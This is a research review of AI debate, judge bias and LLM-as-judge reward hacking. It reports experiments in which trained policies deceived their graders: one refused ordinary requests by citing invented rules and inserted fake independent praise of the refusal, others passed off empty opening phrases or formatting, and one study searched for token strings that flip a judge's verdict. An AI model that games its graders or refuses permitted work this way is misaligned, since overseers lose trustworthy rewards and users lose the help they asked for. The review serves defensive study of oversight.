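In *When Debate Fails*, a paper from a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models to play this game. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters played both roles, and a stronger model, GPT-5-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the human judge.

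According to the theory, Bob should be able to adapt to Alice's current strategy, so he trained at every iteration and she trained at every fifth. Bob's training minimised the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the truth. Always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25. Alice trained with GRPO and earned a higher reward when she exposed Bob's errors and reached correct answers.

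Almost nothing improved. Guan and Hou list four assumptions of the theory that broke down.

| What the theory assumes | What happened |
|---|---|
| Bob's probabilities come close to the truth | His Brier score fluctuated, with no steady improvement |
| Alice breaks claims into stable, relevant parts | Her subclaims drifted away from the original claim |
| The players respond well to each other | Alice's reward stayed near or below zero, and her behaviour barely changed |
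| The final judgement is reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

In the smallest model's run, Bob's accuracy stayed at about 60%. In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice offered subclaims that had little to do with the question, and Bob gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%, even though he could read the passage. These failures reinforced each other because Bob couldn't give useful verdicts on irrelevant subclaims, which left him little to learn from and left Alice no consistent errors to exploit.

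Guan and Hou conclude that the main problem is structural, because ordinary training may not teach models the honesty that the rewards favour in theory. Their evidence doesn't establish this. The models were very small for the task, the debates were short, and the largest model completed only 120 iterations in four days. Guan and Hou write in the abstract that the players learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator, but Alice's policy hardly moved from its starting point, so Alice can't have learned much of any strategy. They also acknowledge that they didn't test obfuscated arguments. The results show that the protocol requires skills that small models lack, but not what would happen with models that have them. Guan and Hou sensibly propose teaching Bob to give accurate probabilities before letting the players compete.

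A later protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), may be easier to train. It removes the probabilities. Alice breaks down her claim and says which parts are true. Bob then either shows that the argument is too fragile, in which case Alice loses, or picks a part to examine further. Suppose Alice says two thirds of the studies support the drug, when at most half do. She must then have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the studies, so if Bob picks at random from those she called supportive, he has at least a one in four chance of catching her.

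In this version, honest play is each player's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question. In prover–estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on what Alice does, and the guarantee holds only on average. Li and colleagues expect their version to be more stable in training, but have not tried it with language models.

Even with stable arguments, the reward could be sparse. If Bob has a one in four chance of picking a false part in each of five rounds, he catches a lie in about one debate in a thousand. That gives a training algorithm little to learn from, though it is far better than searching every branch of the argument, which would mean checking more than nine billion small claims if each claim had 99 parts. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that returns verdicts.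 Both protocols assume that those verdicts are right, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their method leaves open the problem of systematic errors in human judgement.

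## Human and model judges who start out wrong or biased

People also make systematic errors of judgement. Someone who believes that no aircraft has ever flown reliably faster than sound will misjudge many claims about aviation in the same direction, and a model trained against that person could learn to exploit the belief. Two experiments from October 2026 measured how well debate corrects judges who start with a false belief, and how easily a debater's style sways them. Neither trained the debaters against the judges, so the results show some of the judges' weaknesses but not how quickly debaters would find them through training.

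### How a few errors can decide a debate

Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of the questions people normally ask. When a debate narrows to one small question, as in the example about counting primes, a dishonest debater may be able to steer it to a question in that 1%. If so, the judge will be wrong in almost every debate, even though it would score 99% on a fixed test of those normal questions.

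*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, proposes a partial remedy. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, but that nobody knows which ones. In the debate, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may choose a set of questions, up to the share ε, and replace the judge's answers to them with his own. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives that many errors, whichever questions they affect.

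In the earlier example of a drug tested in 99 studies, Alice's argument still holds with five answers reversed if 66 of the studies support the drug, but not if only 50 do.

However, the protection depends on which questions ε is a share of. If it is a share of all the questions anyone might ask, Bob could rewrite every answer that matters, because the 99 studies of one drug are a negligible part of that total. A reader raised a similar objection below the post. If ε is instead a share of the questions that trained debaters put to the judge, the assumption is harder to defend, because those may be strange questions that people often get wrong.

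Bob also can't list every answer he would reject. The post suggests freezing a copy of Bob at the start, checking on a sample of questions that the copy doesn't reject too many answers, and then asking it about each answer as it comes up. But the copy would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, which UK AISI acknowledges could be very hard.

### People who started with a false belief

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies that many people know little about. They also matched each technology with a true and a false general belief. For supersonic flight, the false belief was that nobody has built an aircraft that can reliably reach the speed of sound. One pair of statements concerned American policy in the 1970s. The true statement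 was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and then decided that such flights were not viable. Someone who held the false belief would prefer the false statement.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. The human judges had first stated their general belief, which was false for about half of them. They chose between the two specific statements before and after the debate. In the consultancy condition, a single copy argued for one of the statements, which was false in half of the sessions, and the judge could ask it questions. The analysis covers 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models across all conditions.

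| | Correct before | Correct after | Switched to the true statement | Switched to the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 people | 4 people |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 people | 18 people |

The gain from debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). Consultancy didn't improve accuracy, but it raised the judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than debate did.

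The final scores alone don't establish that debate is better. They differ by nine points, which chance could explain in groups this small, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started ten points lower. The direction in which people changed their minds is stronger evidence. Of the people who switched, 19 of 23 moved to the true statement after a debate, compared with 16 of 34 after consultancy.

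These verdicts would still make a weak reward, because the debater with the true statement would win only 57.6% of the time. Judges with the false general belief improved the most, but only 44% of them chose the true statement, up from 20%.

A developer might get more accurate verdicts by keeping only the confident ones. In a larger pool of people who had read debates, 61% were correct overall. Just over a quarter of the pool put their confidence at 85 or more, and 75% of that group were correct.

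Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people who had read a debate about a different but related claim. For example, a judge who had learned that supersonic airliners once carried passengers might be more likely to believe that an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight. Accuracy on these related claims was 58.4%, which was not significantly different from guessing (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple comparisons). The paper describes the benefit of debate as carrying over to related claims, but this result does not support that.

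### Model judges

The same debates helped model judges less. The table gives results for models that started with whatever they already knew.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
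| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and Gemma, a small open model, became significantly worse. Claude Sonnet 4 fell by six points, which was not significant at the 5% level, but its fall from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy was significant.

The gains were probably small because the larger models already knew most of these facts from their training data. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Prior knowledge doesn't explain why Gemma, the weakest judge, lost so much when it had plenty to learn. Gemma may have been unable to evaluate the arguments.

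Carro and colleagues prompted each model judge to hold a true or a false general belief, so that some judges started out wrong. Sonnet initially chose the correct statement 91% of the time with the true belief and 13% with the false one. Debate moved these figures further apart, to 93% and 8%. In the consultancy runs, they started at 92% and 11% and moved closer together, to 75% and 21%, as if Sonnet deferred to whichever side it heard. The effect of debate varied between models. With the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%.

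A judge assigned a belief may not behave like one that actually holds it. The prompt told the judge to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept choosing false statements may have been obeying the first instruction rather than failing to follow the argument. The results without assigned beliefs are therefore a better guide to what a developer would see.

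### Whether a jury corrects the error

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) propose juries as a remedy in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and a jury with varied members might reduce that risk. The argument is theoretical and depends on the jurors not all sharing the error. If they do, a majority vote preserves it and a larger jury doesn't help, as with the panels that judged answers without a debate. Voudouris and colleagues leave open several questions about jury design, including whether jurors should deliberate and how much weight to give their confidence.

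After the experiment, Carro and colleagues formed 72 human juries, each made up of three people who had read the same debate. Under a simple majority, the share of correct juries rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the juror's confidence, the share rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were statistically significant (p = 0.028).

Most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. In the conditions that supplied the jurors, individuals were right about 59% of the time after a debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach a correct majority about 63% of the time, almost exactly what the juries achieved. Weighting votes by confidence raised the number of correct juries only from 45 to 47. Even with weighted votes, juries in which most members had started with the false general belief were right only 44%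 of the time.

Discussion didn't help people either. After small groups discussed the debate they had read, 62.2% of their members were correct, compared with 63.0% before, but their average confidence rose by five points.

No voting rule made a significant difference to model judges' accuracy. Juries of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, assigned a mixture of beliefs, went from 50.5% correct to 53.8% under a simple majority and from 52.5% to 55.3% under weighted voting. Juries of seven did not gain significantly more. Making the three copies discuss the debate until they agreed significantly lowered accuracy, from 49.0% to 44.0%.

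The one encouraging result came from seven-member juries that mixed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Discussion raised the jurors' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). But their accuracy before reading the debate was 61.3%, so the debate and discussion together added only three points. Each juror also had an invented demographic profile, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the profiles from the effect of mixing models.

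The juries of identical models did worse partly because their members conformed. In juries of three that didn't have to agree, a juror in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for a juror in the majority. Correct jurors gave way more often than wrong ones, so conforming did more harm than good.

| Jury | Correct minority jurors who gave way | Wrong minority jurors who gave way |
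|---|---|---|
| Three identical models | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven identical models | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge debate's premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the evidence is thin. In an analysis that accounted for the jurors' confidence, correct minority jurors in identical juries were not significantly more likely to give way (p = 0.22). The jurors with the false belief may also have held more firmly to their prompts. The reversal in seven-member mixed juries is statistically much clearer and supports the case for varied membership.

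### Debaters who exploit a bias

A judge with no false belief about the subject may still respond to how a debater argues. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four short detective stories that have known culprits. One model accused the culprit, and another accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had most often thought guilty. Each debater described the case, argued for its accusation and gave a rebuttal. The human judges read the debate but not the story, and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

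In most debates, one side used a tactic aimed at a known bias:

- **Anchoring:** it kept returning to the facts in its opening statement and organised everything else around them.
- **Verbosity:** it used more words and supporting detail to make the same case.
- **Jargon:** it used legal, forensic or other professional language that added no information.
- **Fallacies:** it relied on a faulty form of reasoning, such as a hasty generalisation.

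Each tactic appeared equally often on the culprit's side and on the innocent suspect's side, which separates the tactic's effect from the effect of being right. The researchers wrote 64 such debates and four without any tactic. They kept a debate only if the tactic had moved the verdict of at least one of six model judges towards the side using it and had moved none the other way. This puts mild selection pressure on the debates, so the results describe tactics that had already swayed at least one judge.

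Of the 297 people who judged these debates, 174 (59%) sided with the debater who used the tactic. About half would have done so if the tactics had no effect. Liu and colleagues estimate the average shift at 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Estimates for the four individual tactics ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

Tactics may have affected the two sides differently, which the average doesn't show. In the debates without tactics, 71% of judges chose the side that spoke first. Giving that side a tactic didn't help, as 67% then chose it. Giving the second speaker a tactic raised its share from 29% to 50%. Tactics may therefore matter most to a debater who would otherwise lose, though only 72 people judged the debates without tactics.

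The paper also reports that judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. But the speaking order was fixed within each story, and the two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first also appear to have been the easier ones, so the effect of speaking order can't be separated from differences between the stories.

Spotting a tactic gave judges limited protection. Only 88 people correctly identified which side had used one. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but they were no better at finding the culprit. The debater using the tactic was telling the truth half the time, so distrusting that debater led judges away from right answers as well as wrong ones. Judges were also asked about tactics after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already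 decided against it.

The judges' confidence did not predict their accuracy either, in contrast to what Carro and colleagues found. Judges who rated their confidence six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time, so a developer would have gained nothing by keeping only the confident verdicts.

Many judges explained their choice, and Liu and colleagues sorted the explanations by the kind of evidence they used. People who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. In a story about a stolen necklace, for example, the thief's pointed heels had left marks in the carpet, while an innocent colonel wore a baggy suit with pockets large enough to hide the necklace. Of those who relied on physical evidence in that story, 29 of 34 named the thief, compared with 4 of the 16 others. Yet across all the stories, people who relied on physical evidence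 sided 69% of the time with the debater who used a tactic.

The exception was a few people who looked for contradictions in what the characters said. Of the eight who did this in a debate where one debater used a tactic, only two sided with that debater, compared with 119 of the 188 others who gave an explanation. Four of the eight could also say which side had used the tactic. All eight had judged the easiest story, in which a mother claims that her missing son left his packed lunch on the kitchen counter, although the lunch is in his school locker. Eight people are too few to show that looking for contradictions protects a judge, and the other stories may not have contained a contradiction so easy to find.

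Liu and colleagues propose asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before reaching a verdict, much as legal scholars have proposed checklists for courtroom judges. They haven't yet tested whether this would make people harder to sway.

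## Judges trained to reason before they score

Liu and colleagues suggest that human judges assess the evidence and the logic before reaching a verdict. Similarly, a developer can train a model judge to write out its reasoning before it gives a score. In March 2026, researchers at Meta and Yale University compared such judges with judges that score immediately, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. A stronger model rated the policies trained by the reasoning judges far more highly than those trained by the other judges. But when the researchers read the more highly rated policies' answers, they found that these policies had learned to deceive the stronger model as well.

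### A reference judge and its imitators

The tasks were general requests to a chatbot, most of which have no answer key, so the team used gpt-oss-120b, a strong open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, in place of ground truth. This reference judge scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the team fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to give the same scores.

Some of these judges, with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, learned to output a score immediately. Others, with up to 8 billion, first learned to copy the reasoning that the reference judge had written before each score. They then went through reinforcement learning with a reward that falls with the squared error. If *s* is the reference judge's score and *ŝ* is the trained judge's score,

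reward = 1 − (*ŝ* − *s*)² / 81,

where 81 is the largest possible squared error. If the reference judge gives an answer 7, a judge that gives it 6 earns 0.99, one that gives it 4 earns 0.89, and one that gives it 0 earns 0.40. An output that isn't a whole number from 0 to 9 earns −1.

The second stage, reinforcement learning, mostly taught the judges to avoid malformed outputs. After the copying stage, 5% to 10% of their outputs were malformed, for example because the text repeated endlessly. Reinforcement learning reduced that to below 1%, possibly because GRPO gives the most weight to rare outcomes in a group, so a single malformed evaluation among eight would dominate the update.

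The team then trained three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) against the judges for up to 1,200 steps. To get a finer reward than a whole number, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. A judge that puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 gives a reward of 7.4. The reference judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out requests, but those scores were not used in training.

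The team had seen policies try to trick judges in preliminary runs, so it used the judges' prompt to instruct them to check for answers crafted to win a high score and to rate those answers very poorly.

### Similar test scores, very different policies

On a fixed test of 738 answers, reasoning made little difference once the judges were fine-tuned. Scores measure agreement with the reference judge, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. Fine-tuning raised the 14B non-reasoning judge's score from 42 to 88. The reasoning judges scored 86 with 4 billion parameters and 89 with 8 billion. A developer relying on this test would have chosen the 14B non-reasoning judge over the 4B reasoning one.

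In training, the 14B judge did much worse. Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum reward of 9, while the reference judge's scores for the same answers rose and then fell steeply. With larger judges, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later, but none of the four judge sizes prevented the fall. A penalty for moving away from the original model didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths the team tried.

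Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, also found that a larger judge from the same model family helps but doesn't solve the problem. Wang trained small policies on school mathematics against judges that answered yes or no without reasoning. Late in training, Qwen2.5 judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters accepted 99%, 86% and 47% of a 0.5B policy's wrong answers. The 7B judge had accepted 16% at the start. Size was a poor guide across families, since a Llama judge with 8 billion parameters accepted 76%. The policy's accuracy never clearly rose under any judge, and under the smallest Qwen judge it fell from 33% to 9%. Training this policy on the answer key for the same number of steps didn't clearly help either, so the judges may not explain the lack of improvement, but they do seem to have caused the fall.

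Policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also ended up with almost the highest possible reward, but this time the reference judge's scores kept rising too. They rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained against the smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached a higher peak than those trained against the non-reasoning judge of the same size, but then got worse.

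### Deceiving the reference judge

The sudden rise came from a trick the policies had learned. They refused ordinary requests by citing a rule they had invented, and added text that praised the refusal and was presented as an independent assessment. The reference judge gave 9 out of 9 to a reply that refused to write a 350-word essay on the habits of successful people. The Llama policy used this trick consistently in the 100 or so answers the team read.

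The team rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times, and even added rules aimed at this trick, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it. OpenAI had trained that model with attacks of this kind in mind.

The Llama policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which a judge, here OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. On 250 creative-writing requests, the policy beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in 89.6% of comparisons. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, ranked ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On the benchmark's harder technical questions, it scored 39.1%. The two Qwen policies scored lower on the benchmark, which the team attributes to differences between the starting models.

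### What a stronger grader adds

A stronger grader can't reveal errors that it shares with the training judge. In the Meta experiment, shared errors were likely because the training judges had learned from the reference judge. An answer that deceived a training judge therefore had a good chance of deceiving the reference judge too.

The reference judge's falling scores revealed the hacking when the policy was trained with non-reasoning judges. With reasoning judges, however, the training judge, the reference judge and a public benchmark all gave the policy excellent scores, and the team discovered the problem only by reading the answers. A small sample would have been enough, since a chatbot that refuses to write essays is easy to notice. A developer who relies on a stronger grader should therefore also have people read some of the highest-scoring answers, particularly after a sudden rise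 in scores.

How far the deception would spread is less clear. GPT-4.1 is a different model from the reference judge, and on Arena-Hard it compared two answers instead of scoring one. But OpenAI made both models, so they may share blind spots. The team chose GPT-4.1 over the benchmark's other standard judge, Google's Gemini 2.5, because GPT-4.1's results are easier to reproduce. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a judge from another company would have been fooled. Zhou's policy fooled judges from two companies that had no part in its training, which suggests that switching to another company's judge isn't a reliable protection.

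A researcher's blog post, *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026), describes a similar case that happened by accident. The score of a Qwen3-4B policy trained on GPT-4o's verdicts rose from about 5% to about 95% on a separate set of factual questions, with an abrupt jump around step 400. Only 6.7% of the answers marked correct contained the right answer. The policy had learned a style of headings, bullet points and bold text that the judge accepted. Three other models trained in the same project showed nothing unusual, so a developer can't assume that a judge is safe to train against because one policy trained on it without problems.

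### What the judges took from the reference judge's reasoning

The Meta team varied how they trained the judges to find out why the reasoning judges produced such different policies. The table shows each judge's agreement with the reference judge on the fixed test and how the reference judge rated the resulting policies.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies, as rated by the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
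| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without copying | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, copied short reasoning (about 43 tokens) | 79.9 | Worse hacking than with medium reasoning |
| 8B, copied medium reasoning (about 200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but below long reasoning on average |
| 8B, copied long reasoning (about 980 tokens) | 89.3 | Kept rising |
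| 4B, copied long reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |

Agreement on the fixed test predicts very little here about how a judge's policies turn out. Three judges scored about 86, but their policies had three different outcomes. A non-reasoning judge given a rubric written by the reference judge for each request had the highest agreement, and its policies still hacked it.

Reasoning alone was not enough either. One 8B judge learned to reason only through reinforcement learning, with the same reward but without copying the reference judge's reasoning. Policies trained against it hacked it much as policies hacked the non-reasoning judges. The original Qwen3-4B, which can reason but was not fine-tuned for this task, produced only a limited improvement.

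The team concludes that supervising a judge's reasoning, and not only its scores, can be critical. The results also fit a less encouraging explanation. A judge that copies the reference judge's reasoning at length may also copy its blind spots. A policy trained against that judge would then learn answers that deceive the reference judge, while a policy trained against a judge with different blind spots would learn answers that the reference judge marks down. On this view, the rising scores reflect how closely the trained judge resembles the reference judge. Both explanations could be partly true, since the slow improvement before the trick appeared may have been genuine. Ratings by people, or by a reference judge that was not used to train the other judges, could distinguish between them.

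The length of a judge's reasoning seems to affect more than its test scores. The 4B judge with long reasoning and the 8B judge with medium reasoning agreed with the reference judge equally often, but policies trained with the 4B judge were rated higher. The 4B judge was also slower to run. The team set aside as many processors for the reasoning judges as for training the policies.

In a further test, the judge compared two answers and picked the better one. The policy wrote a group of answers to each request, and each answer's reward was the share of the others it beat. On a fixed test, the fine-tuned 8B judge agreed with the reference judge on 94.8% of pairs when it reasoned first and 90.0% when it didn't. As before, the policy hacked the non-reasoning judge, while its scores rose when it trained with the reasoning judge. Training with comparisons took about six times as long as training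 with single scores, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers.

The resulting Llama policy was even more deceptive. It made up extra requirements that its answers met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own. The policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard technical questions, where o3 scored 86.8%. These scores are corrected for style; without the correction, the policy won 99.2% and 97.2% of comparisons. For the technical questions, the benchmark instructs the judge to write its own answer first, but this evidently offered little protection. The judge still gives a separate verdict afterwards, which commit-first judging doesn't allow.

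### A contrary result with stories

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) found that judges that did not reason trained better policies than judges that did. The experiment used pairs of stories from Reddit. The reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, fine-tuned to predict which story had received more votes, and it was right for 79% of held-out pairs. Smaller Qwen3 judges learned from its verdicts, and policies then trained on the smaller judges' preferences between new stories.

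At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed test than the non-reasoning judges. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the reference judge preferred the best stories from the policy trained by the non-reasoning judge. The average lead was 126 points on the Elo scale used in chess, equivalent to winning about two in three head-to-head comparisons. Policies trained by reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, losing 130 points on average, compared with 60 for policies trained by non-reasoning judges.

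More training could make a judge worse as a source of reward. A 4B reasoning judge was right 79.2% of the time on the fixed test after 250 steps and 82.3% of the time after 300, but the policy trained with the later version did worse.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, and judges trained that way also failed in the Meta experiment. The Raychev judges couldn't have copied the reference judge's reasoning, because it gave its verdicts without any. In both experiments, the reference judge gave the highest scores to policies trained against the judges that worked most like it. Raychev and colleagues suggest that this similarity may explain their own result, since the reference judge and the non-reasoning judges may have kept the same preferences from their original models, but they haven't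 tested this.

Other evidence suggests that the lead may not reflect better writing. When a different Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred the story from the non-reasoning judge's policy in 42, which is close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories from that policy at its peak began with the same line. Neither experiment settles whether a judge should reason first, because the final grader in both was a model that had also trained the judges.

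### Training judges by reinforcement learning

Other researchers have focused on making judges more accurate. A verdict on a labelled pair is either right or wrong, so a judge can be trained by reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, even when the work it judges has no such reward. Two of these methods, J4R and Think-J, reached major conferences in 2026, but their reported results cover only judging benchmarks, not policies trained against the judges.

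*J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) addresses judges that change their verdict when the two answers swap places. Judges do this more often on hard reasoning questions, where they may be guessing. In training, the judge evaluates each pair of answers 32 times, 16 in each order. The method compares each verdict both with the others in the same order and with all 32, so the judge learns to treat the two orders as one problem.

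Grouping the orders together matters because GRPO scales rewards within each group. Raychev and colleagues gave their judges a bonus for being right in both orders, but the bonus doubled the reward for every correct verdict in a group, so the scaling cancelled it out.

On JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs, Xu and colleagues counted a judge as correct only if it was right in both orders. Their method raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's score from 49.1% to 56.9%, compared with 52.0% for ordinary GRPO and 50.3% for GPT-4o. The judge's score on a test of helpfulness and safety in ordinary chat fell from 83.3% to 77.8%.

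In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) first taught a judge to reason using 707 examples for which DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning. They then applied reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding the judge for picking the better answer. This raised a 7B judge's score on RewardBench, a standard test of judges, from 77.4% to 85.3%, and a 32B judge's score from 86.5% to 90.5%.

An earlier version, *Think-J* (2025), explains why the judge was not used as a reward. The judge only compares pairs, and the researchers had no data to train it to score single answers. The Meta team's method of counting wins is one way around this, but it takes a lot of computation.

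The Think-J researchers tried having the judge score each answer out of 100, with a reward based on the gap between the two scores. The judge hacked this reward by pushing scores to extremes such as 0 and 100, and the 7B judge's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 82.0%. Several variations on the reward failed to stop this. The Meta team's squared-error reward doesn't have this weakness, because it gives the judge a target score for each answer. If the reference judge gave an answer 6, a judge that gives it 9 gets a lower reward than one that gives it 7. But this reward requires target scores, and in the Meta experiment they came from a model that the policies later learned to deceive.

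## Judges trained on the tricks that fooled them

The Meta team added rules to its reference judge's prompt to stop one trick, but the trick still worked. A developer can instead retrain the judge on examples of a trick, labelled as incorrect answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* after a judge's mistakes had ruined one of their training runs.

### High scores for empty answers

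In that run, the policy was Qwen2.5-7B and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B. The judge saw each question, the policy's response and the correct answer, and replied yes or no. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its responses were the same short phrase, the kind people write before they start solving a problem, and nearly all the rest were similar. These phrases contained no answer, yet the judge accepted about 90% of them.

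Zhao and colleagues then tested ten judges on ten empty responses, made up of punctuation or opening phrases, across five sets of questions. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted them 81% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 67%, GPT-4o 15%, Claude Sonnet 4 12% and OpenAI's o1 6%. Some rates were much higher than these averages. General-Verifier, a small model trained specifically to check answers, averaged 10% but accepted one of the responses 87% of the time on one set of questions.

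Testing Qwen2.5-72B on ordinary answers would not have revealed that it could be fooled. Its verdicts on those answers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 with human verdicts (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

The Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted empty responses more often than those with 7 and 14 billion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large model may solve the question itself, compare its own solution with the correct answer, and accept the response without checking it. In support of this, removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate on school mathematics from 88% to zero, though the rate on general reasoning questions only fell from 62% to 50%. Commit-first judging should avoid this failure, because an empty response contains no answer to match.

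Having the judge reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts was not a reliable fix. It lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 67% to 51% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 13% to 40%.

### The repair

Zhao and colleagues retrained a judge as follows.

1. They started with 160,000 examples from earlier work, each with a question, its correct answer, a policy's answer and a verdict.
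2. They picked 20,000 of the questions at random and had GPT-4o-mini solve them step by step.
3. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually just restates the task.
4. They labelled these openings wrong, after checking that none matched the ten test responses.
5. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on all 180,000 examples.

They call the resulting judges Master-RMs (master reward models). The table compares the 7-billion-parameter version with the model it started from and with a judge that others had fine-tuned on the 160,000 examples alone. The last two columns give kappa on ordinary answers.

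| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one set | Agreement with GPT-4o | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned without openings | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuned with openings | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The retrained judge almost never accepted an empty response, and its verdicts on ordinary answers did not get worse. Errors had already fallen by more than nine tenths after fine-tuning on ordinary examples without the openings, although some of that drop may come from the prompt, which differed from the original model's. Adding the openings helped mainly on one set of general reasoning questions, where it cut the average error rate from 5.2% to 0.7%.

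### What the repair covers

The method is easy to apply because nobody has to check the 20,000 new examples. Each is an opening sentence with no answer in it, which is wrong whatever the question. But when a solution is plausible and wrong, someone has to know that it is wrong before a judge can learn from it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that a developer needs some check from outside the training run to find such solutions. The run's record of questions, answers, verdicts and weight updates is consistent with many different accounts of which accepted answers are correct.

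Zhou's policy gave definite answers to every problem and still fooled judges from three companies, so teaching the judges to reject empty openings would not have stopped it. Judges also make errors of substance when they grade with rubrics. In the medical experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, GPT-4o-mini increasingly gave the policy credit for criteria that its answers did not meet. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that these mistakes rose from 39% to 65% of newly credited criteria during training. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. A better judge therefore helped, but retraining the judge on empty answers would probably have done little.

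Zhao's judges also had the correct answer to compare with, so the experiment doesn't show whether the repair would work for open-ended tasks, which have no such answer.

Zhao and colleagues never trained a policy against the repaired judge, which is the largest gap in the evidence. This omission is common, and Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

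### A repaired judge under training

One of the seven comes from *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), which also automated the search for tricks. A judge is a language model, so it can predict what text is likely to appear where the policy's answer goes. The search builds strings of up to seven tokens from these predictions and keeps any that change the judge's verdict from no to yes. Because the strings are likely text, a policy could plausibly write them during training.

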